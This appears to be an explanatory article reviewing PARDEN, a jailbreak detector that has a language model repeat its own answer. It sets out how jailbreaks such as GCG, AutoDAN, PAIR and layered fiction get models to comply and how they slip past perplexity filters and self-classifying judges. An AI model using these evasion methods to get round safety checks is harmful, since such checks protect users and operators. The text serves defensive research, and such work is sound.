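# PARDEN: detecting jailbreaks by asking a language model to repeat its own output

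## Jailbreaks and models that check their own answers

PARDEN is a method for detecting jailbreaks of large language models. After a model writes an answer, PARDEN sends it back to the same model and asks it to repeat the answer. It treats a refusal or a poor copy as a sign that the answer was harmful. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) presented the method in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In their tests on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, PARDEN raised far fewer false alarms than a detector that asks the model directly whether its answer is harmful.

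Developers build such models in two stages. First they train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, harmful or not. Then they fine-tune it on requests paired with the replies they want, and on ratings from people or other models. The training data matches harmless requests with helpful answers, and harmful requests, such as a question about how to commit cybercrime, with refusals, usually in stock words like "Sorry, I can't help with that". Fine-tuning makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests, but it does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge, so the model can still produce harmful answers.

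A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often framing the request as role-play or fiction, and search programs generate others. Many work by getting the model to start its answer as if it were going to comply. The model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so an answer that opens with "Absolutely!" tends to continue complying rather than turn into a refusal. Zhang and colleagues call this the auto-regressive trap.

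*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests and statements for testing how often an attack succeeds. Researchers often use it to measure both attacks and defences. The paper also introduced GCG, an automated attack whose prompts usually contain a stretch of gibberish, unlike those of AutoDAN, an automated attack by Zhu and colleagues, which read as ordinary language.

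An operator who does not want to depend on refusals alone can add a check before or after the model answers. A prompt filter checks the user's input. Blocking a prompt takes little computation because the model then writes nothing, but the attacker controls every word the filter checks and can keep rewording the prompt until it passes. The filter also misses harmful instructions that arrive after the user's first message. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak defences, point out that a model working as an agent also takes in retrieved documents, stored memory and tool outputs, any of which can carry such instructions.

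An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Because the model wrote this text, a disguise that worked in the prompt may be gone. The filter has to wait for the model to write the answer, which adds delay, and for an agent the check may come too late. In one of Mia and colleagues' experiments, a defence based on self-evaluation reduced the share of harmful final answers to zero, but about 94 percent of the agent's plans were still unsafe. This matters much less for a chatbot that only produces text, the setting PARDEN addresses.

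### Two earlier detectors

Zhang and colleagues compare PARDEN with one filter of each type, both from 2023. The prompt filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, proposed rejecting any prompt above a cut-off. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The filter would then react to the gibberish an attack adds and ignore the harmful subject itself. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten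 tokens, which stops a short burst of nonsense from vanishing into the average of a long message.

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks, letting through at most 1 percent of the attack prompts on five open models. But it also rejected about 6 percent of harmless instructions in its plain version and 9 percent in its windowed one, and Jain and colleagues judged that dropping one ordinary query in ten would be untenable. They thought the filter would be more useful as part of a larger system that ran further checks on suspicious prompts. The filter also can't detect harmful requests written in fluent English, because their perplexity is similar to that of harmless text.

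Self-classification checks the answer instead. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023; cited in PARDEN under Helbling's name) pasted a model's answer into a fresh prompt that asked "Does the following text contain harmful content" and required a fixed yes or no. The checker can be a second copy of the model that wrote the answer. It needs no extra training and never receives the attacker's prompt. Because it has the whole answer from the start, it avoids the auto-regressive trap.

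Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and from Llama 2. They reported two standard rates for detectors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. GPT-3.5, checking its own answers, reached a TPR of 98 percent with no false positives. Llama 2 matched that TPR, but its FPR was 9 percent when the question came after the text and 42 percent when it came first, with false alarms that included answers to ordinary requests such as how to open a spreadsheet. When Llama 2 checked GPT-3.5's answers, the FPR was 38 percent even with the question after the text.

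The paper's claim that self-classification cuts attack success to virtually zero rests only on the true positive rate, so a detector that flagged everything would support the same claim. The sample was also easy, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers and included no GCG jailbreaks, having failed to get GCG to work. Llama 2 sometimes didn't follow the required format, so a person had to sort its replies into yes and no.

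Later work has reported better results for self-classification than for the perplexity filter. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that models asked to evaluate attacked text stayed accurate where Llama Guard, a model Meta trained specifically to classify harmful content, failed. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the prompt of Phute and colleagues and a perplexity filter by Alon and Kamfonas as baselines for its own defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna, an open chat model with weak defences of its own.

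| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Self-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | 88% | 88% | 4% |
| PAIR | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 83% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 88% |

(The AutoDAN here is a different attack from the one in the PARDEN paper. Two groups chose the same name in 2023.) The perplexity filter stopped GCG but had no effect on the other attacks. The GCG result may not be reliable either. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a test on Llama 3 in which 62 percent of GCG prompts passed a perplexity filter, along with every prompt from five other attacks. A looser cut-off or a different batch of GCG prompts could explain the difference from 2023.

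Self-classification worked well against four attacks but poorly against DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. A plausible reason is that the answer is also fiction, so the harmful content is still disguised when the model checks it. On Llama 2, which already refuses far more often, no attack succeeded more than 12 percent of the time with the same check.

In 2026, Mia and colleagues got more mixed results from a similar self-evaluation defence, which they tested against nine attacks on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Average attack success fell from 34 percent to 18 percent. The success rate of an attack that writes requests in cipher fell from 40 percent to zero, while that of TAP, which refines its prompts automatically, fell only from 40 percent to 38. With the defence on, the system refused about 5 percent of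 250 harmless prompts, slightly fewer than without it. Its errors were therefore mostly missed attacks, whereas Llama 2's errors in 2023 had been mostly false alarms, but the two tests differ in too many ways to call that a trend.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences, including a self-check, on ten small open models. The defences handled straightforward attacks, but long prompts with many steps of reasoning consistently got past them. None of the models in these 2025 and 2026 tests had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how well a much larger current model would judge its own answers.

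Zhang and colleagues suspect that the yes-or-no question is part of the problem, because safety training teaches a model to refuse but gives it little practice at labelling.

### Scoring a detector

A plain yes or no gives a detector one TPR and one FPR. Many detectors produce a score instead, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the value at which a score turns into a flag. Suppose a detector gives each answer a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a researcher tries it on 10 harmful and 10 harmless answers (the numbers are invented):

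- Harmful: 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 45, 30
- Harmless: 65, 50, 42, 35, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, 2

With the threshold at 55, the detector flags eight harmful answers and one harmless one, for a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 10 percent. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches one more harmful answer and adds two false alarms, so the TPR rises to 90 percent and the FPR to 30. (PARDEN's score runs in the other direction, with low values as the suspicious ones, but the trade is the same.)

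A threshold of 55 is more accurate than one of 40, sorting 17 of the 20 answers correctly against 16. But accuracy counts every error equally. If letting a harmful answer through does ten times the damage of blocking a harmless one, the errors at 55 (two misses and a false alarm) add up to 21 units of damage, while those at 40 (one miss and three false alarms) add up to only 13. A company running a homework helper and one running a chemistry assistant could sensibly choose different thresholds for the same detector. The choice also depends on how common harmful answers are. If only one answer in a thousand is harmful, an FPR of 10 percent means blocking roughly a hundred harmless answers for every harmful one the model produces.

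A researcher who publishes a detector cannot know any of this about its future users, yet Zhang and colleagues complain that most work on jailbreak defences reports a single setting. They argue for the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the detector catches most harmful answers while raising few false alarms.

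The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this in one number, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The invented example has 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer, and the harmful answer gets the more suspicious score in 93 of them, so the AUC is 0.93.

In practice, AUCs can be much worse and vary widely with the attack. For a perplexity filter on a Llama 2 model, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.43 and 0.97 across eight kinds of hand-written jailbreak. An AUC of 0.43 is below 0.5, which means the filter tended to give those jailbreaks lower perplexity scores, marking them as more ordinary text, than it gave harmless prompts.

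AUC also has a drawback, because it gives weight to the whole curve, including thresholds where the detector blocks half of all harmless answers and nobody would use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the FPR at the threshold where the TPR reaches 90 percent, which is closer to what an operator would want to know.

To compare self-classification with PARDEN across a range of thresholds, Zhang and colleagues had to turn the model's yes or no answer into a score. A language model assigns every candidate next token a raw number, its logit, before converting these numbers into probabilities. They subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", which gives the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", and varied the threshold on that difference. This requires access to the logits, which they had for the open models, Llama 2 and Mistral. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which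 they reached through a commercial interface, they had only the text of the reply, so they could calculate only a single pair of true and false positive rates instead of a curve.

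## How PARDEN works and why repetition might help

PARDEN replaces the yes-or-no question with a copying task. Before the user sees the model's answer, the operator's software sends it back to the same model in a new prompt. This second call, the repeat request, contains nothing from the user's original message.

The new prompt lists five items in brackets. Items a to d are fixed samples, each the first line of a harmless answer. They introduce a haiku about a moonlit night, a database query for the three highest salaries, a choice of wines, and a sorting of words by topic. Item e is the answer under test. The instruction after the closing bracket is "Please safely repeat them in the same order as they are presented." None of the samples shows a refusal, so if the model declines to copy item e, the refusal comes from its safety training, perhaps prompted in part by the word "safely".

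In Zhang and colleagues' formula for the repeat request, the samples appear again after the instruction. The instruction ends with the marker that closes the user's turn, so the second set seems to be at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had already copied a to d and only e remained. The paper does not explain this placement, but it fits the rest of the method. If the model had to copy the samples first, the opening of its reply would be about a haiku and would contain no information about the answer under test.

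The software then computes a BLEU score between the copy of item e and the original, which is near 1 for a good copy and much lower for a refusal. If the score is below a threshold t, PARDEN flags the answer as harmful and gives the user the second reply, normally a refusal, instead of the first. Otherwise the user receives the original answer.

Zhang and colleagues chose to compare the two replies, rather than simply send everyone the second one, because models make small copying errors that would damage harmless answers. Under their rule, however, a harmful answer that the model copies badly can also get a low score, and the user would then receive the bad copy. An operator could prevent this by sending a fixed refusal whenever the score is low, but this would also block harmless answers that the model copied badly.

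Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. PARDEN sets the temperature to 0 for the repeat request, so the model always picks the most probable token. Random choices would only add copying errors. The first answer can use any temperature.

The copy does not have to be complete. A model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, so it can refuse at once even if the harmful part comes near the end of the answer. The software can therefore stop the copy after n tokens, cut the original to the same length and compare the two. This saves time because each token the model writes needs its own pass through the model, and with a fixed n the number of passes does not grow with the length of the answer. The shortcut depends on refusals coming at the start of the reply. If a model copied a harmless introduction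 and stopped only at the harmful part, a short copy would match the original.

### Scoring the copy

Researchers devised BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 to score machine translations against human ones. PARDEN treats copying as translation from English into English. The formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of k-unit sequences in the copy that also occur in the original. Each sequence counts only as often as it occurs in the original, so a copy can't score well by repeating one matching word. The weights wₖ set how much each sequence length counts. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a copy that is shorter than the original, which matters little here because PARDEN cuts both texts to the same length.

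Zhang and colleagues computed BLEU with NLTK, a free toolkit for processing language. By default, NLTK's *BLEU Score* code, by Lee, Li and colleagues, gives sequences of one, two, three and four units a weight of 0.25 each. For texts of equal length, BLEU is then the fourth root of the product of the four shares of matching sequences.

This example uses two invented answers of ten words each and counts in words. The first is "Put the pasta in boiling water and stir it once", which the model repeats but changes the last word to "twice". The second is a piece of fake news, "Breaking news: hackers have emptied every account at the bank", and the model replies "I cannot repeat the text because it could cause panic".

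| Sequences that match | Copy with one wrong word | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Two words | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Three words | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Four words | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0 |

The four shares for the copy multiply to 0.6, whose fourth root is 0.88. The refusal has only the word "the" in common with the original, so at least one of its shares is zero, which makes its whole score zero.

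The paper's scores for harmful answers are much higher than this, averaging 0.435, against 0.946 for harmless ones. A refusal to repeat a fake news story about a cyber attack scored 0.49, although the parts of the two texts printed in the paper share no three-word sequence. Another refusal, in response to a malware script, scored 0.045. The paper does not specify whether the units were words, tokens or characters, so an operator who wants to use PARDEN has to choose a threshold by testing their own implementation.

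A low score also doesn't always mean that the model refused. Zhang and colleagues describe harmless texts as fixed points of repetition, meaning that repetition leaves them unchanged, but they noticed that models copy atypical, gibberish text poorly. An answer full of unusual strings could therefore cause a false alarm even if the model tried to copy it.

### Why a model might refuse to repeat its own answer

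A model may refuse to repeat an answer it wrote a moment earlier. This is partly because the repeat request includes the whole answer from the start, which avoids the auto-regressive trap.

Self-classification has the same advantage, so the trap can't explain why PARDEN would do better. PARDEN may even lose some of that advantage. If the reply begins with ready-made copies of a to d, the model is already complying when it reaches item e and has to break off to refuse. This probably reduces false alarms, because copying is the easiest way to continue, but it may also let some harmful answers through.

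Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to domain shift, their name for the gap between refusing, which safety training teaches, and labelling, which self-classification requires. In one example, they induced Claude 2.1 to write a list of violent threats. When asked to classify the list, the model replied that it did not have enough context to judge, but when asked to repeat it, the model refused and called such statements harmful. They describe evasive answers like the first as common but don't count how often they happened.

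The experiments do not isolate domain shift as the cause of PARDEN's advantage, because the two methods differ in several ways. PARDEN's prompt includes four samples and the word "safely", while the self-classification prompt, as Yang and colleagues reproduce it, has neither. PARDEN's score compares whole passages, and the classifier's score uses the odds of a single word. A cleaner test would give the classifier some labelled samples, or train a model to label text as well as to refuse, and check whether self-classification then matched PARDEN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that kind of training as future work.

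*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also uses refusal as a signal, for a similar reason. Its defence has a model guess which request could have led to an answer, sends that guess to the protected model, and blocks the answer if that model refuses. On GPT-3.5, this stopped 88 percent of attacks by PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. Having the model rate its own answer stopped 66 percent. But backtranslation also removes the disguise from the request, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing either.

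A test on Vicuna by Wang and colleagues supports PARDEN's shortcut of stopping early. When they looked for a refusal in only the first 20 tokens of the second reply, the defence stopped 96 percent of GCG attacks instead of 98 percent, and the average time for an ordinary prompt fell from 87 seconds to 50. The model with no defence took 42 seconds.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Researchers can investigate more directly whether refusing and labelling are different abilities by studying a model's internal workings. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones, then shift the hidden state along that direction and see how the output changes.

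In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal state. Pushing the state along either direction could make models, including Llama 2, refuse harmless requests. The researchers then added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

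So a model can be inclined to refuse a request without judging it harmful, and the domain-shift argument needs some separation of this kind. The same research gives less support to the idea that refusal is the better signal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness signal. It was 75 percent accurate with Qwen2 on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3.

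PARDEN avoids part of this problem because its second call does not include the prompt that suppressed the refusal in the first. Self-classification may also use the harmfulness signal poorly, since a model can represent information internally and still answer a question about it badly. However, Zhao and colleagues studied users' requests and did not test how models judge or copy their own answers.

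*HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and finds that jailbreaks suppress them before the model starts to write. It introduces a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together in both prompts and responses. If this makes refusals follow harmfulness more closely, it could make PARDEN more reliable.

### What the wording could change

The word "safely" might make a model better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, or it might just make the model refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured these effects separately for system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share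 of safe requests that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. In terms of the ROC curve, a change in c moves the model along its curve, while a higher d′ lifts the curve.

System prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering and 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing. It moved in the same direction in all 13 models. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. d′ was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more readily without reliably improving d′.

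If repeat requests work the same way, "safely" would produce more refusals of harmful and harmless answers alike and would barely improve the AUC. The wording would then be a less likely explanation for PARDEN's advantage, and domain shift a more plausible one. But the evidence is indirect. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested no repeat requests, and they measured refusals throughout, so they didn't compare refusing with labelling. They also gave the three commercial models only 28 to 30 requests each.

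The wording of the request could still matter to an operator, because it could change how many answers the model copies and how many it refuses to repeat. Since a model usually does one or the other, most scores should fall into two groups, and moving the threshold within the gap between them would change few decisions.

PARDEN also has its own domain shift. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for harmful content, but someone who asks for a copy of a harmful text already has the text. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a plain request to repeat harmful text a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. A developer who agrees has little reason to train a model to refuse such requests, even though PARDEN needs those refusals.

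Zhang and colleagues see another advantage in using the model's own refusals. When developers retrain a model to refuse new kinds of content, PARDEN picks up the change without extra work. Self-classification might pick up some of the change too, since it uses the same retrained model. Retraining could also change how faithfully the model copies text, and the operator would then have to choose a new threshold.

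### Attackers who know about the check

The remaining argument for PARDEN is that the checker receives only text written by a model, not the attacker's prompt. Jailbreak prompts are often strange, while a model's output is by definition typical of what the model writes. An output filter is also harder to target directly than a prompt filter. Zhu and colleagues, for example, got around prompt filters by designing AutoDAN to keep perplexity low. This argument again applies equally to self-classification.

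Attackers can influence the output that PARDEN asks a model to repeat, but Zhang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows that PARDEN is in use. This is a serious omission for a security method. Rando and colleagues warn that the original evaluations of some language model defences overestimated how robust those defences were, and that attacks can also mislead models that act as judges.

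Wang and colleagues ran such a test on backtranslation, letting PAIR refine its prompts against the defended system instead of the model alone. The share of attacks that backtranslation stopped fell from 98 to 94 percent on Llama 2, from 88 to 76 percent on GPT-3.5, and from 94 to 56 percent on Vicuna. The drop was largest on Vicuna, which had the weakest safety training of the three. PARDEN depends on safety training in the same way, though its drop might be larger or smaller.

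## What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues knew of no standard collection for evaluating jailbreak defences, so they built one with both harmful and harmless answers to test PARDEN. For the harmless answers, they sampled 552 instructions, including one about unit tests in Python, from open-instruct-v1, a public set of instructions for training chat models, and had the models answer them. They describe no separate test on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, which a cautious model is more likely to refuse.

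Harmful answers were harder to collect. AdvBench contains 520 "harmful behaviours", mostly instructions such as a request to build a bomb, and a set of "harmful strings", mostly insults, including racist remarks and death threats. The published attacks succeeded on only 60 of the behaviours, and the researchers obtained most of their harmful answers with a further technique. They then checked the results by hand and kept 484 real jailbreaks for Llama 2 and 539 for Claude 2.1. Claude produced too few harmful answers to the behaviours for a test, so its 539 must come from the strings.

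The mix of jailbreak techniques matters for an output filter only if it changed how the answers read. The bigger limitation is probably that AdvBench requests and most answers to them are blunt. Disguised answers, like the layered fiction that got past self-classification on Vicuna, are likely to be rare in this data.

### Llama 2 checking its own answers

The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 both to write answers and to check them. Self-classification scores each answer by subtracting the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit. A threshold of zero gives the model's own yes-or-no verdict, and a threshold below zero also catches answers for which the model leans only slightly towards "No". The results table labels this baseline "Classifier-Suffix", which suggests that the question came after the text. That order gave Llama 2 fewer false alarms in 2023 tests by Phute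 and colleagues.

| | Self-classification | PARDEN | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.660 |
| FPR at 90% TPR | 24.8% | 2.0% | 64.5% |

At 90 percent TPR, self-classification and PARDEN each catch about 436 of the 484 harmful answers and miss 48. Self-classification wrongly flags about 137 of the 552 harmless answers, and PARDEN about 11. The paper calls this a "roughly 11x" reduction, although the ratio is 12.4. (Dividing the difference between the two rates by the smaller one gives 11.4, which may be where the figure comes from.)

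PARDEN raised only 11 false alarms, so the exact ratio of self-classification's false positive rate (FPR) to PARDEN's is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the rates on 1,000 random samples of their data and found a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points for PARDEN's FPR. One standard deviation either way puts PARDEN's FPR between 1.1 and 2.9 percent and the ratio between about 9 and 22. If its FPR were two standard deviations above the reported value, PARDEN would still raise less than a sixth as many false alarms as self-classification.

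PARDEN can catch 90 percent of harmful answers with an FPR of at most 2 percent, but its AUC implies that catching nearly all of them would mean flagging many more harmless answers. One minus the AUC is the average FPR as the TPR rises from zero to 100 percent, which for PARDEN is 4.2 percent. Since the FPR never exceeds 2 percent up to a TPR of 90 percent, it must average between 24 and 42 percent over the last tenth of the harmful answers.

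BLEU scores averaged 0.946 for harmless answers, with a standard deviation of 0.087, and 0.435 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.157. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the AUC would be about 0.998. The actual AUC is lower, probably because the model copied some harmful answers almost perfectly and refused to copy some harmless ones or copied them badly. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 false alarms were refusals and how many were bad copies, which matters to an operator because better copying would fix only the bad copies.

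The paper doesn't describe setting aside separate answers to check the threshold. The researchers seem to have found the 90 percent threshold on the same answers they used to measure the FPR. This probably introduces little bias, because they adjusted only one number on about a thousand answers and did the same for self-classification.

The comparison with the perplexity filter is less exact. That filter scores prompts, and many of the harmful answers did not come from the attack prompts alone. The researchers therefore assumed that every attack prompt would have produced a harmful answer alone, which they say probably overestimates the filter's TPR. They drew the prompts in equal parts from GCG, which the filter should catch easily, and AutoDAN, which it should mostly miss. Because the mix was equal, the filter's AUC of 0.660 is the average of its AUCs for the two attacks. If it had ranked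 every GCG prompt correctly, its AUC on AutoDAN would have been 0.32, well below chance. The 0.660 is therefore mostly a result of the mix and would change with a different share of GCG prompts.

### Other pairs of models

PARDEN can also have one model copy another's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested ten combinations of writer, checker and AdvBench list in which the checker was a safety-trained model (Llama 2 or Claude 2.1). PARDEN did better than self-classification in nine of them. The table shows six of the ten.

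| Answers by | Checked by | Harmful set | Self-classification (TPR, FPR) | PARDEN (TPR, FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | Behaviours | 90%, 24.80% | 90%, 1.99% |
| Mistral | Llama 2 | Behaviours | 90%, 66.67% | 90%, 7.43% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | Strings | 90%, 1.81% | 90%, 0.36% |
| Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 | Strings | 90%, 13.41% | 90%, 10.69% |
| Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.1 | Strings | 69.20%, 2.72% | 90%, 1.09% |
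| Llama 2 | Claude 2.1 | Behaviours | 76.65%, 1.09% | 76.65%, 1.27% |

Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 had opposite weaknesses as classifiers. To catch 90 percent of Mistral's harmful answers, Llama 2 also had to flag two thirds of the harmless ones. Claude 2.1 rarely flagged harmless answers but missed many harmful ones. When asked for a verdict on its own offensive strings, it caught 373 of 539 and wrongly flagged 15 harmless answers. PARDEN caught 485 and wrongly flagged 6. Claude often replied that it lacked context, which may explain some of the misses if the researchers counted such replies as "not harmful".

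PARDEN helped least where self-classification already worked well or where the checker was copying another model's text. Llama 2 already recognized its own offensive strings well, so PARDEN only cut the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent. On Claude's strings, the rate fell from 74 to 59 percent. Llama 2 may copy Claude's harmless answers less faithfully than its own. It may also have copied more of Claude's offensive strings, which would force the threshold up and flag more harmless answers. The published rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The 2 percent rate may not hold for an operator who wants to save money by having a small model check a larger one's answers.

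PARDEN did slightly worse than self-classification in only one comparison, with 7 false alarms against 6 when Claude 2.1 checked Llama 2's answers to the harmful behaviours. The rule for choosing which figures to report matters more than this loss. Claude gave only a plain verdict, so self-classification had one fixed pair of true and false positive rates. The researchers reported PARDEN's rates at a 90 percent true positive rate (TPR) if they beat that pair. Otherwise, they lowered PARDEN's TPR to match self-classification's and compared the false alarms.

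The researchers used the lower TPR for both tests of Claude on harmful behaviours. With answers by Mistral, for example, PARDEN had an FPR of 1.27 percent, against 4.17 percent for self-classification, but at a TPR of only 64 percent. At a TPR of 90 percent, PARDEN's FPR must have been at least 4.17 percent, or the researchers would have reported it there. Claude's strong results, including an AUC of 0.9875, therefore come from the tests on insults and threats. Its results were weaker on harmful instructions, which are closer to what most people worry about.

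The ten tests also share most of their components, including two checkers and the same 552 instructions, so nine wins out of ten are weaker evidence than nine independent wins. But most of the gains are too large to be luck, and they appear with models from two developers.

### How much to copy, and what the samples contribute

Zhang and colleagues measured the AUC on Llama 2 for copies of several lengths, with and without the four sample texts in the repeat request.

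| Tokens copied | AUC with samples | AUC without samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.757 |
| 20 | 0.946 | 0.860 |
| 40 | 0.951 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| Full answer | 0.954 | 0.941 |

With the samples, five tokens are enough to beat self-classification's AUC of 0.922, so the check can take very little compute. The AUC of 0.958 in the main comparison matches the result for 100 tokens, so the researchers apparently did not pick their best setting for it.

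PARDEN detects jailbreaks slightly less well when the model repeats the full answer than when it repeats only the first 60 tokens. The researchers found that copies often start perfectly and become less faithful as they go on. The mistakes must become more frequent, because a constant rate would not lower the scores of longer copies. BLEU measures the share of matching sequences, not the number of mismatches. One likely reason for the increase is that each token depends on the ones before it, so after the first mistake the model is continuing a text that already differs from the original. Stopping at 60 tokens excludes the later mistakes, which keeps the scores of long harmless answers high.

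The drop from 0.960 to 0.954 is small, though, and less than the standard deviation of 0.0066 that the researchers give for PARDEN's AUC. The different lengths were tested on the same answers, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests. Still, the evidence that short copies improve accuracy is weak, and it is safer to conclude only that they don't reduce it.

The samples matter most for short copies. Without them, the AUC at five tokens falls to 0.757. A model with no pattern to follow may begin with something like "Sure, here is the text", which would fill the five tokens before the copy started and make a harmless answer look much like a refusal. The opening words matter less over 60 tokens or more.

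This experiment also suggests that the samples don't fully explain PARDEN's advantage over self-classification. With full copies, PARDEN reaches an AUC of 0.954 with samples and 0.941 without them, compared with 0.922 for self-classification, so more than half of the gain remains without the samples. Domain shift could explain the remaining gain, but the other differences between the two methods were presumably still present. The paper gives no FPR at 90 percent TPR for the version without samples, so it is unclear how much of the large drop in false alarms would remain.

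### When harmful answers are rare

Nearly half of the answers in the main test were harmful. In ordinary use the share is far lower, and this changes what a flag means. If π is the share of answers that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. At the settings from the main test, PARDEN catches 90 of the harmful answers. It also flags 2 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 2,000, so about 4 percent of its flags are correct. Self-classification also catches 90 but flags almost 24,800 harmless answers, so about 0.4 percent of its flags are correct.

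PARDEN is about twelve times better by this measure, but it still raises 22 false alarms for each harmful answer it catches. A company could not ban users based on a single flag, and reviewing 2,000 flags by hand to find 90 harmful answers would be slow. PARDEN's own response to a flag is milder, since the second reply may still be usable when a bad copy causes the false alarm.

If harmful answers were more common, making up 1 percent of the total, about 31 percent of PARDEN's flags would be correct. An operator could get closer to that by running PARDEN only on conversations that a filter needing less compute had already marked as suspicious. For half the flags to be correct at the original rate of one harmful answer in a thousand, the FPR would have to fall to 0.09 percent with no loss of TPR. A test on 552 harmless answers can't measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm would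 give an FPR of 0.18 percent.

### Filters in live use

Reported rates for some current filters are in that range. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models trained on examples generated from written rules to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version raised refusal rates by 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a successor flagged 0.05 percent of queries in live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

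Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries. The paper's flag rate covers all flagged queries, including any flagged correctly, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is at most 0.05 percent. The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the older design, and compared with that, the improvement in false alarms would be much smaller.

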